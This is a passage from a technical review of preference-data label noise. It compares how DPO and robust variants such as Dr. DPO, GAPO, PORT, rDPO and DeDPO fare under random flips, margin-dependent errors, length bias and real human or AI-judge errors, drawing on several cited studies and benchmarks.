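Uniform flips still describe some mistakes reasonably well. People in the memory study failed to repeat 26% of the choices they had called clear. If all of these were reversals, and each choice had the same independent chance of being a slip, that chance would be about 15%. The true figure is probably lower because some people may have moved to a tie or changed their minds for a reason. But if errors happened only on close pairs, we would not expect many such changes. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" also look more like arbitrary clicks than a consistent bias.

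Human errors may also be more independent than those of AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the inference datasets. But this comparison favours people, because the reference is the majority verdict of the same pool of annotators and would share any bias most of them had.

Researchers can also make errors more random on purpose. Shuffling the order of responses, for example, randomises which response benefits from position bias. In Kohli's inference tests, when a judge's verdict was unreadable, the program assigned an effectively random label so that the failures wouldn't favour one answer. Only 28 cases were affected, but 21 came from a single model, so a fixed default answer would have distorted that model's results more than the others'.

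The table shows which assumption of uniform flips each pattern breaks. "More annotators" in an entry means more labels for the same pair.

| Pattern | Margin-dependent or systematic? | Do more annotators average it out? | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary slips by one person | neither | yes | none, if everyone slips equally often |
| Close calls and unstable ratings | margin-dependent | yes, but slowly for the closest pairs | same error rate for every pair |
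| People's preference for length or confident tone | systematic | only if annotators don't share it | errors don't depend on content |
| Individual leniency or use of ties | systematic within one person's labels | partly, if the pool is varied | same error rate for every annotator |
| AI judge's position bias, random order | mostly margin-dependent | yes, if the order varies between verdicts | same error rate for every pair |
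| AI judge's position bias, one system always first | systematic | no, if the judges share the bias | errors don't depend on content |
| AI judge's length bias | systematic, strongest on close pairs | no, if the judges share the bias | errors don't depend on content |
| AI judge's preference for related models | systematic | only with judges that make different mistakes | errors don't depend on content |
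| Errors shared between AI judges | either | only up to about $1/\rho$ votes | errors are independent |
| Processing fault that affects one kind of response | systematic | no | errors don't depend on content |

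## Do methods that win under random flips also win under patterned errors?

Few studies have compared the same methods under both random and patterned errors. The results so far suggest that methods mostly keep their ranking when the patterned errors fall on close pairs. When errors favour responses with a particular feature, the ranking can reverse, but the evidence comes from a single experiment.

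### A bias towards shorter responses

That experiment appears in *Learning Where It Matters*, which proposes a robust method called GAPO. For each batch of pairs, GAPO finds the small change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the batch's average margin, then computes how much that change would reduce each pair's own margin. Pairs whose margins would fall most get the least weight in training, on the theory that the model's preference between those responses is fragile.

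The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH with DPO, Dr. DPO and GAPO. In one series of runs they flipped labels at random. In another they chose which pairs to flip by response length, so that the labels taught the model to prefer shorter responses. The table gives some of the reward accuracies in percent:

| Method | Random flips, 20% | Length-dependent flips, 20% | Length-dependent flips, 40% |
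|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.9 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 64.2 | 49.2 | 44.9 |
| Dr. DPO's lead | +1.3 | −5.1 | −7.1 |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips, but did worse than DPO when the rate of length-dependent flips was 20% or more. A developer who tested only random flips would have chosen Dr. DPO over DPO, which would have been the wrong choice at those rates of length-dependent flips. GAPO did best overall under both kinds of error.

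The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for this test. HH has about 9,000 test pairs, so if the researchers used all of them, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. Dr. DPO's lead of 1.3 points at 20% random flips could be partly due to chance, although it led at the other rates too. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for deficits of 5 and 7 points.

Dr. DPO's scores under length-dependent flips are also below 50%, so the model ranked more test pairs against their labels than with them. Uniform flips at these rates only weaken preferences and shouldn't make a model worse than guessing. If 55% of the test labels favour the longer response, a model that always chose the shorter one would score 45%, close to Dr. DPO's result at a flip rate of 40%. The Dr. DPO model may have learned little besides the length rule.

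Dr. DPO's weighting could make this problem worse, because once a model has learned that shorter responses win, Dr. DPO gives less weight to correct labels that favour a longer one. GAPO, according to the paper's analysis, tends to reduce a pair's weight more if the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the rest of the batch. Pairs whose labels favour the shorter response presumably push in a similar direction, so GAPO may dampen a shared bias that Dr. DPO reinforces. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

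### What the flip rate means in that test

The paper describes the length rule only as flipping pairs selectively by response length to create a "shorter is better" bias. The natural way to do this is to flip only pairs in which the longer response had won. But the paper doesn't specify whether a flip rate of 20% means 20% of all pairs or 20% of the pairs that the rule could flip. The table shows how much this matters if the longer response wins in half of the original pairs:

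| Stated flip rate | Share of all pairs: wrong labels overall | Share of all pairs: wrong labels where the longer response is better | Share of eligible pairs: wrong labels overall | Share of eligible pairs: wrong labels where the longer response is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

If the rate is a share of all pairs, a 40% rate reverses the preference in every comparison where the longer response is better. A flexible model would then learn half the pairs correctly and half backwards, and score about 50%. DPO's 52.0% fits this reading. If the rate is a share of eligible pairs, no preference reverses, and the drop would have to come from a small model relying on length as a shortcut.

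At a stated rate of 20%, length-dependent flips left DPO 8.6 points lower than random flips did. Depending on how that rate is read, they produced either the same number of wrong labels as random flips or about half as many, so they did more damage per wrong label either way.

The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of bias, a preference for short responses. Human annotators and AI judges more often favour long ones. An experiment with that more common bias might show less damage, because HH's test labels probably reflect some of the crowd workers' preference for length, so some of the learned bias would be scored as correct.

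*Learning Where It Matters* also tested a larger model, Mistral-7B, but only with random flips. After training on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, GAPO scored 27.8% and Dr. DPO 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that adjusts win rates for response length. A difference of 0.4 percentage points is almost no reason for a developer to prefer one method to the other.

### Errors on close pairs

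Dr. DPO did much better in *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten methods under two kinds of added error. The paper's own method, also called PORT, weights each token (a word or part of a word) instead of each pair. It lowers the weight where the model assigns the losing response's token an unusually high probability compared with the token at the same position in the winning response.

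The researchers trained on the harmless part of HH with 40% noise. In one set of runs they flipped labels uniformly, and in the other they made flips more likely for responses with similar scores, following Im and Li's model of an uncertain labeller. They say that the second kind simulates "systematic annotation errors". But the chance of a flip depends only on the score difference, so these are margin-dependent errors, and they favour no feature. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The table gives six of the win rates:

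| Method | Uniform flips | Lead over DPO | Margin-dependent errors | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORT | 65.9 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 9.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8 | 8.4 | 58.5 | 5.0 |
| rDPO | 58.4 | 5.0 | 55.3 | 1.8 |
| cDPO | 57.6 | 4.2 | 54.8 | 1.3 |
| IPO | 54.2 | 0.8 | 52.6 | −0.9 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 0 | 53.5 | 0 |

The ten methods ranked in almost the same order under random flips and patterned errors. Only DPO and IPO swapped places, and they were within a point of each other under both kinds of error.

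It predicted the size of the benefit less well. PORT's lead over DPO shrank by about a quarter and Dr. DPO's by two fifths, while rDPO and cDPO lost about two thirds of theirs. This pattern makes sense because rDPO and cDPO apply the same error rate to every pair, whereas the rate of margin-dependent errors varies across pairs.

A further reason may be that DPO already allows for some errors on close pairs, because it assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues find in their theoretical analysis that reweighting brings no benefit if labellers err exactly as often as the model predicts, since only randomness beyond that leaves something to correct. However, this also suggests that DPO should do better under margin-dependent errors than under uniform flips, and its win rate was practically the same under both.

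The evaluation used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of at least five points. Every method answered the same prompts, which makes comparisons between methods somewhat more precise, but not precise enough to trust a lead of one or two points. The study also reports the share of answers a safety classifier judged safe, but this adds little independent evidence because it matches the win rate unusually closely. For example, three results from three different methods and two flip rates all have a safety rate of 0.48 and a win rate of exactly 61.8%.

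### The same harm but a different remedy

In 2024, Gao and colleagues asked whether the kind of error matters for plain DPO when the noise rate is the same, and whether the same remedies work for each kind.

The researchers used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the gold reward model and trained a language model with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue. The smaller model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. Because the gold reward model defined the correct label for each pair, the reference labels contain no hidden errors. The gold reward model also judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before preference training.

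The researchers then added errors in three ways:

- They flipped every label with the same probability.
- They had a simulated labeller choose the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, as in Im and Li's model, where $\Delta$ is the gold score difference and $\gamma$ is the labeller's uncertainty.
- They added random errors from a bell curve to both gold scores and labelled the response with the higher resulting score as the winner. This imitates an imperfect reward model.

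For each method, they adjusted the settings until the noise rate reached a target between 5% and 50%.

The second and third methods are almost the same. In both, the chance of an error is 50% for tied responses and falls along an S-shaped curve as the score difference grows. When the two curves are set to produce the same overall noise rate, they differ by only a percentage point or two for any given pair. The experiment therefore compares uniform flips with two versions of margin-dependent errors. None of the three methods produces errors that favour a feature such as length.

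At the same noise rate, the three kinds of error were similarly harmful, with no significant differences over five to ten runs. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise rate matters but the type of noise does not.

This is slightly surprising, because confusing two nearly equal responses seems less harmful than confusing a good one with a bad one. Perhaps two effects roughly cancel. Uniform flips mislabel more of the clear pairs, but they leave more of the close ones correctly labeled, and a model may need those to learn finer distinctions.

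As a remedy, the researchers tried dropping every pair on which the gold reward model was not confident enough. Their confidence measure depends on how far apart the two scores are, so the filter removes close pairs whether or not their labels are wrong. With a threshold of 80% confidence, it removed more than half of the data. It still improved results consistently under both versions of margin-dependent errors, at every noise rate and on both tasks, but it didn't help under uniform flips.

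A calculation with their settings shows why. An 80% threshold keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.39. For summaries with 20% noise, the simulated labeller uses $\gamma = 0.9$. It mislabels almost half of the closest pairs, 18% of pairs at the threshold and 3% of pairs whose scores differ by 3. Filtering therefore removes the labels most likely to be wrong. With 20% uniform flips, filtering removes more than half of the pairs but leaves the error rate at 20%.

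A developer who tested this filter only with random flips would have rejected it, although it works well for errors on close calls. Testing only with random flips can also lead developers to adopt a poor method. Stronger regularization, whether by increasing $\beta$ or randomly switching off more of the network during training, generally failed to help under any of the three kinds of error.

Filtering would probably help less in practice, because Gao and colleagues took the confidence values from the same gold reward model that defined the correct labels, whereas developers have to use an imperfect one. If the imperfect model favoured longer responses, it would be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length, and the filter would keep many of the labels that this bias had made wrong.

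### Whole groups of reversed pairs

Xu and colleagues tested their method FA-DPO, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, on errors that fit neither category. They scored each pair with a formula based on the responses' lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the margin between the two responses. They adjusted the formula until the desired share of pairs scored above 0.8, then flipped those pairs. The score therefore determines exactly which labels are wrong, apart from errors already in the data.

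These errors don't favour longer or shorter responses, because the features don't depend on the order of the two responses. For instance, if the formula selects pairs with a large difference in length, it reverses all their labels, whether the longer or the shorter response was better. But the flip probability within the selected group is 100%, so every label there marks the worse response as preferred.

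The effect is easiest to see on Golden HH, where the better response is usually obvious and DPO reached 98.9% accuracy without added flips. Suppose that a model learns the reversed labels as easily as the correct ones. With 20% of pairs reversed, it should get about 80% of the unaltered test pairs right. The first row of the table gives this prediction, and the other rows give the accuracies for Pythia-1B:

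| | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the model learns every flip | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| DPO | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| ROPO | 93.3 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| cDPO | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

DPO, ROPO and cDPO all stayed within four points of the prediction, so ROPO and cDPO gave almost no protection by this measure. rDPO helped at 10% and 20% but was worse than DPO at 40%.

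Win rates on the same dataset look quite different. With 20% flips, DPO's answers beat those of the model before preference training only 30% of the time. ROPO and rDPO won about 54% of the time and cDPO 62%. These methods seem to have learned the wrong rankings about as thoroughly as DPO, yet they wrote much better answers. A study that reported only one of the two measures would mislead readers about whether robustness carried over.

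Results on UltraFeedback were also mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ROPO kept an accuracy lead of about 2 points over DPO. At 40% flips, rDPO had a higher win rate than DPO in only two of the four combinations of model and dataset. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, rDPO beat DPO in all six combinations at 40% random flips. The two studies use different models, opponents and judges, and Xu and colleagues don't include uniform flips in their main experiments, so the kind of error may not be the only reason for the difference.

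FA-DPO's own accuracy barely fell, even with 40% of the labels reversed. But the test matches its assumptions, as uniform flips match rDPO's, because the errors come from a formula that includes length and FA-DPO estimates errors with the same type of formula. The researchers made the task harder by letting it use only the length features, without direct access to the other causes of the flips. On UltraFeedback it was more accurate with 30% flips than with 10% (71.0% against 67.2%), presumably because a larger group of reversed pairs is easier to find. The result shows that a method can correct even reversed preferences if its assumptions are close to the truth, but not that FA-DPO could handle a bias toward long answers, since its features don't indicate which response is longer.

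### Misjudged strength

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests "systematic shift noise", which is milder than the systematic errors its name suggests. The study trains reward models on seven-level ratings, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), and its method learns the boundaries between levels from the data. The researchers moved between 25% and 100% of the ratings by one level to imitate annotators who use the scale differently.

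Trained on data with every rating altered, the reward model scored between 80.8% and 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% when trained on the original ratings.

But a shift of one level can't reverse a preference. It can turn +2 into +1 or +3, and +1 into a tie, but never +1 into −1. Even if every rating in a dataset moves, no labels are reversed, though some ties appear or disappear. If the shifts go up or down at random, they also don't favour a particular kind of response. The result is useful for developers who collect graded ratings, because it suggests that annotators needn't agree on the difference between "better" and "much better". It provides no evidence about cases where annotators choose the wrong response because it is longer.

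The same study's random-noise test replaced half of the ratings with arbitrary ones, and accuracy fell to 76%. This test is harsher because an arbitrary rating can change the winner. The two tests' results therefore differ because the tests reverse different numbers of preferences, and the difference is little evidence about whether random errors are more harmful than patterned ones.

### Which results carry over

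The evidence partly supports extending random-flip results to margin-dependent errors. Methods in the PORT experiment ranked almost the same under both kinds of error, and Gao and colleagues found that both harmed DPO similarly. The mathematics also supports this, since margin-dependent errors weaken preferences without reversing them. But developers should expect smaller gains than in the random-flip test, especially from methods that assume a single error rate. They also can't rely on that test to judge a filter that removes close pairs.

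There is no comparable support for extending the results to systematic errors. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO shrank by two fifths when errors moved to close pairs, but it fell behind DPO when errors favoured shorter responses. These two results come from different models and measures, so they aren't a controlled comparison, and one experiment can't establish how often such reversals happen. GAPO kept its lead in the length test, so a method that wins under random flips may also win under a systematic bias. However, Dr. DPO's accuracies under random flips did not indicate that it would fall below DPO in that test.

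## What happens when the errors are ones that labellers really made?

Training methods can rank very differently on real errors than on random ones. The clearest evidence comes from image classification, where researchers know the correct answers and can train on the same images with either human errors or matching random ones. There is much less evidence about preference data, and it comes mostly from attempts to clean datasets whose true error rates nobody knows.

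### New human labels for old images

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and its labels contain very few mistakes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid 747 online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images, with three workers labelling each image. The workers earned three cents for every ten images and had two minutes to label them. The researchers blocked people whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but they never rejected an answer for being wrong.

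Three workers labelled each image in CIFAR-10N. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%. The dataset also has a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. These are all real human errors, but no annotation project would choose its labels this way. CIFAR-100N has one new label per image for a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 40% of those labels are wrong. However, the reference label is sometimes debatable. For some photos of a man holding a flatfish, the reference label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

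For comparison, the researchers made a synthetic version of each set. They counted how often workers had mistaken each class for each other class, then drew random labels with the same frequencies. The synthetic labels therefore have the same error rate and the same confusions between classes, for example between trucks and cars. They differ only in which trucks are mislabelled. Every truck in the synthetic version is equally likely to get a wrong label, whereas workers presumably erred more on trucks that look like cars.

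The same procedure would flip every preference label with the same probability, because the two classes are interchangeable, which leaves only the overall error rate to match.

To check that human errors depend on the image, Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five groups of similar-looking images and compared the confusion rates within them. The human labels differed significantly from the synthetic ones in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and about half of the CIFAR-100 classes.

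### How human errors changed the ranking

Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of network on both versions, using standard training and 17 robust methods. The table shows some of the test accuracies for the set with 40% errors, with ranks out of all 18 methods.

| Method | How it works | Human errors | Matched random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | ignores suspicious labels but keeps the images | 92.6 (1st) | 93.6 (1st) |
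| CAL | allows for errors that depend on the image | 85.4 (3rd) | 85.8 (12th) |
| Co-teaching | trains only on images with a low loss | 83.8 (4th) | 85.7 (14th) |
| ELR | holds the network to its early predictions | 83.6 (6th) | 81.9 (18th) |
| Label smoothing | same idea as cDPO | 82.8 (10th) | 86.7 (7th) |
| GCE | bounded loss, similar to ROPO's | 80.7 (13th) | 87.1 (3rd) |
| Standard training | no allowance for errors | 77.7 (17th) | 86.7 (8th) |
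| Backward correction | same idea as rDPO | 77.6 (18th) | 86.8 (6th) |

Standard training reached 92.9% accuracy on the clean labels. Human errors lowered this by 15 points, and random errors by only 6. This is probably because people mislabel ambiguous images, whose visual features can support the wrong label. Wei and colleagues found that their network became confident in wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors.

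Across all 18 methods, the rank correlation between the two rankings is practically zero. Some of the reshuffling is chance, because many of the scores under random errors lie within a point of each other. But 16 of the 17 robust methods beat standard training under human errors, while only seven did under random ones. The pattern was similar with the first worker's labels, 17% of which were wrong. All 17 robust methods beat standard training on those labels, compared with ten on the random version, so the worst set's unnatural selection of labels doesn't explain the difference.

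In this case the synthetic test made robust methods look less useful than they were. A researcher who used it to screen methods would have discarded CAL and Co-teaching, which gained 6 to 8 points over standard training on the human labels. Someone who only wanted the best method would still have chosen DivideMix, which performed best on both the synthetic and the human labels.

CIFAR-100 gave a much more reassuring result. Human errors lowered the accuracy of standard training by only about one point more than random errors did, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.92. Perhaps a table of confusions between 100 classes captures most of what makes an image hard to label, such as whether it shows a boy or a man. If so, preference data should behave more like CIFAR-10, because a single flip rate captures even less of the pattern of errors than a table for ten classes.

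### Medical images

More recent results are less favourable to robust methods. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten of these methods on seven medical image datasets. They added synthetic errors to four datasets, some at random and some dependent on the image. The other three already contained real errors. In one, a collection of retinal photographs called DRTiD, community health workers supplied the training labels and experts agreed on the reference labels. In another, a program extracted the labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' reports.

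Different methods led under each kind of error. Co-teaching+ and DivideMix had the highest average accuracy under random errors, Co-teaching and CoDis under image-dependent synthetic errors, and SCE and CDR under real ones. DivideMix beat standard training by 26 points on one set of tissue images with 50% image-dependent synthetic errors, but trailed it by 5, 12 and 16 points on the three sets with real errors. Standard training beat eight of the ten methods on two of those three sets and six on the third, DRTiD.

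These results don't show that real errors were the cause, because the images changed along with the errors. Some diseases and disease stages are much rarer than others in the real datasets, and Ma and colleagues found that rare classes cause problems even with synthetic errors. They added synthetic errors at a rate of 20% to a set of skin images in which one class dominates. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, because those classes were hard to learn and their loss was high.

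ROPO and other preference methods that treat high-loss labels as less reliable could fail in the same way. If few prompts in a dataset call for a short answer, correct labels that favour short answers may look like mistakes.

### Removing suspect pairs or reversing them

Unlike CIFAR, preference datasets rarely have known correct labels, so researchers usually have to judge a method for handling wrong labels by the model it produces. Yeh and Li did this for 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 with the labels as published, so all the errors were natural. They then trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, tuned it further with DPO, and scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

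Some of the methods asked GPT-4o to rescore the responses, and others used rules of thumb, such as keeping only complex prompts. The most successful method took a vote among six public reward models and removed every pair for which most of them preferred the labelled loser. Yeh and Li also tried reversing the labels of these pairs, and repeated both treatments on the smaller group of labels that all six models rejected. These are the average rewards:

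| Training data | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Pairs rejected by most models: removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Pairs rejected by most models: reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Pairs rejected by all models: removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Pairs rejected by all models: reversed | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

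Removing the pairs that most models rejected gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Reversing the same pairs raised the reward on HH but lowered it on the other three datasets. Yeh and Li also tested both treatments with five other ways of finding suspect labels, which makes 20 comparisons over the four datasets. Removing beat reversing in 16 of these, and reversing beat leaving the data alone in only three.

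Removing the suspect pairs worked best on all four datasets, which is not what one would expect if their labels were simple flips. Suppose that 70 of 100 suspect labels are wrong and 30 are right. Leaving them in the data gives the wrong direction a majority of 40, removing them gives neither direction a majority, and reversing them gives the right direction a majority of 40. If only 30 of the labels are wrong, the order is the opposite, and leaving them alone is best. Removal comes second in both cases, and by this simple count it could never come first. Since it did, many of the suspect pairs were probably harmful for reasons unrelated to the direction of the label.

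Yeh and Li point to pairs with a poor prompt or two bad responses. If both responses give harmful advice, the model learns from a harmful answer whichever one is labelled as better. Their training procedure probably adds to the effect, because the model first learns to imitate the chosen response in each pair. Reversing a label then only swaps one bad example for another, while removing the pair gets rid of both. Some of the benefit of removal may therefore come from better examples to imitate, not from better labels. Random flips can't reproduce this problem because they change only the label, so reversing it again restores the pair.

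The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models rejected halved the reward, but removing the larger set that most models rejected, which includes all of those labels, raised it by a third. Label quality can hardly explain this, so some of the training runs may have gone badly. The drop to 3.18 looks like the strongest evidence against reversing labels, but it is also one of the least trustworthy figures. The loss of about one point on HelpSteer2 may be better evidence. On UltraFeedback the loss is too small to matter.

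The case for removal is stronger, at least on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, where it raised the reward for all five base models that Yeh and Li tested. It helped three of the five on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2, so its lead on those datasets may be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the measure, since a different cleaning method came first on three of the four datasets when GPT-4o compared answers to 200 prompts. The reward model used for scoring may favour the same kinds of answers as the six reward models used for cleaning.

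PrefCleanBench also includes a robust method, rDPO, trained on natural errors. On the published labels, rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH and 4.90 against 6.32 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also trailed DPO in ROPO's experiments before anyone added flips. Removing the suspect pairs improved rDPO's scores, but not to the level DPO reached on the uncleaned data. Yeh and Li list one set of training settings for all the methods, and better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

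### When reversing a label might be safe

RLTHF, a labelling procedure from Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind FA-DPO), reverses some labels. It starts by having an AI judge label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly the model agrees with each label. It reverses the labels at the very bottom of the list without human review and sends the next most doubtful pairs to human annotators. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the judge's most reliable ones, and repeats the process.

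Xu and colleagues set a strict cutoff for reversing labels automatically. They estimate the score difference above which the reward model clearly agrees with the judge, and reverse a label only if the model disagrees with that label by at least the same amount. On HH and TL;DR, the procedure matched the quality of full human annotation while using 6 to 7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the full set of human labels.

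These gains are compatible with PrefCleanBench's losses. RLTHF combines automatic reversals with human corrections and careful selection of training data, so its overall success can't be credited to the reversals. It also starts from different errors, those of an AI judge, and uses the original human labels as the reference. A reversal therefore counts as correct if it restores the human label, even when both responses are poor. Most of PrefCleanBench's labels originally came from people, so reversing one often meant overruling an annotator.

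RLTHF's strict cutoff presumably helps, but strictness alone wasn't enough in Yeh and Li's experiments, where reversing only the labels that all six models rejected still lowered the reward on three of the four datasets. However, their vote ignored how strongly each model disagreed, the quantity RLTHF uses.

Neither reversing nor removing suspect labels can rely on a reward model to find errors if that model has learned the labeller's bias. In the earlier example of the annotator with a length habit, a flexible model trained on the labels would reject only correct labels, and these rejected labels make up 13% of the dataset. Reversing them would raise the noise rate from 20% to 33%, while removing them would raise it only to 23%, so removal is safer when the model might be wrong.

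RLTHF has a safeguard against a badly misguided judge. Before any labels are reversed, people check a small sample of those that the reward model agrees with most. In the example, however, about 77% of the labels that favour the longer response are correct, so the check might not reveal the problem.

### An AI judge's errors against random flips

PrefCleanBench doesn't include a version of its datasets with random flips instead of natural errors. Very few studies seem to have trained the same methods on the same preference pairs, once with natural errors and once with random flips at a similar rate.

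Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, did so for image generation. They used 5,000 pairs of generated images for which people had chosen the better image. They kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can interpret images, label the other 3,750. Qwen agreed with people on just over 80% of a held-out sample. For comparison, the researchers made a second version by flipping 20% of the human labels at random, presumably in the same 3,750 pairs. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on each version and rated its images with PickScore, an automatic score trained on human choices:

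| Method | Qwen's labels | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |
| DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| cDPO | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| Dr. DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |

Plain DPO came second with Qwen's labels and last with random flips. DeDPO needs some labels known to be human, so it is set aside here. Among the other methods, a developer who tested only random flips would have picked Dr. DPO and rejected DPO, even though DPO did better with Qwen's labels. Dr. DPO also fell behind DPO under another kind of patterned error, one that favoured shorter responses.

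The differences look small, but better data also changes scores only slightly on this scale. DPO scored 21.76 when trained on the 1,250 human labels alone and 21.88 with human labels for all 5,000 pairs. Regenerating the test images with different random seeds changed the scores by only about 0.01. Pham and colleagues don't report how much the scores would change if they repeated the training or drew new flips.

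DPO's result under random flips is suspiciously low. Most labels are still correct when 20% are flipped at random, so adding 3,750 of them should have helped, yet DPO's score fell from 21.76 to 21.49. It scored almost the same, 21.46, with labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, which is no better than chance. DPO's last place under random flips may therefore be partly bad luck, but its lead over the three existing robust methods with Qwen's labels doesn't depend on that result.

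Qwen's errors did less harm to DPO than random flips did, whereas human errors in CIFAR-10N did more harm than random ones. One possible reason is that Qwen's mistakes fell mainly on pairs of similar quality. These results make it unsafe to assume that real errors are always worse for training than random ones.

DeDPO, the method that Pham and colleagues propose, came first in both columns because it can measure the judge's errors instead of making assumptions about them. It has the judge label every pair, including those with human labels, and calculates

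$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \underbrace{\text{average loss with the judge's labels}}_{\text{all pairs}} + \underbrace{\text{average of (loss with human label} - \text{loss with judge's label)}}_{\text{pairs with a human label}}$$

The second part estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the first. If the pairs with human labels are a random sample, the two parts add up, on average, to the loss under human labels, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

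Suppose the judge is wrong on four similar pairs, one of which has a human label. The three unchecked pairs give the better image a target probability of 0. Because only a quarter of the pairs have human labels, DeDPO counts each disagreement between the human and the judge four times, so the checked pair gets a target of 4. The four targets average 1, which is correct. A correction with a single flip rate can't achieve this. However, DeDPO needs enough human labels for every kind of pair on which the judge might be biased.

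Part of DeDPO's lead therefore comes from using information about which labels came from people, which the other methods don't use. On a second dataset with Qwen's labels, DeDPO had no lead over DPO, scoring 21.66 to DPO's 21.69.

Pham and colleagues argue that the other robust methods did poorly because Qwen's errors are systematic. Where Qwen and people disagreed, they found that Qwen favoured images in the style that the prompt had requested, such as a painting. People tended to choose the more photorealistic image, even if it ignored the requested style or left out details. Qwen also often failed to treat words such as "8k" as a request for realism. They illustrate this with four pairs but don't count how often it happened, so it may account for most of the disagreements or only a few. It is also debatable whether Qwen is wrong when the prompt asks for a painting and people prefer what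 looks like a photograph.

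## What if the test labels or the judge are wrong too?

Researchers score a robust method with test labels, an AI judge or a gold reward model, and all of these make mistakes. Random mistakes make the differences between methods look smaller but don't change how the methods rank. Mistakes that follow the same pattern as those in the training data do more harm, because a method that learned those mistakes can score higher than one that avoided them.

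### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose that a model ranks a share $a$ of the test pairs correctly, and that each test label is wrong with probability $e$, whether or not the model is right about that pair. The model's ranking matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured reward accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

With $e$ = 25%, true accuracies of 80% and 70% appear as 65% and 60%. The gap halves, but the better model still scores higher. Even a perfect model would score only 75%. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many test pairs.

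Test errors also make methods look more robust than they are when a study reports accuracy as a share of its peak, as Shen, Sharma and Qin did for reward models. A model whose true accuracy falls from 80% to 70% keeps 87.5% of its peak. Measured with these test labels, its accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, so it seems to keep 92%.

The order is less secure if test errors fall mainly on close pairs, because the gap on each kind of pair then shrinks by a different factor. Suppose that half of the test pairs are clear and have no wrong labels, while the other half are close and have 40% wrong labels:

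| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 94% | 65% | 79.5% | 73.5% |

Model A is actually 3 points better but scores 1 point lower, because its advantage is on the pairs with the least reliable labels. This reversal can happen only if each model is better on a different kind of pair.

### A bias in both the training and the test labels

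Suppose a labelling bias reverses 20% of the test labels, and the training labels have the same bias. A model that copies the bias perfectly scores 100%, while a perfectly correct model scores 80%.

The same thing happens with imperfect models. In the next table, both models are right on 90% of the unaffected pairs. The plain model has mostly learned the bias, so it is right on only 10% of the affected pairs. The robust model has mostly avoided the bias and is right on 70% of them.

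| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 74% | 90% |
| Robust model | 86% | 78% |

When the test label or the judge is wrong about a pair, the robust model is penalized for getting that pair right. A larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The bias doesn't have to be so consistent. The careless annotator in the earlier example mislabelled only 60% of the pairs in which the shorter response was better. A model that always prefers the longer response would agree with 87% of this annotator's labels, although it is right on only 67% of pairs. A perfect model would agree with 80%.

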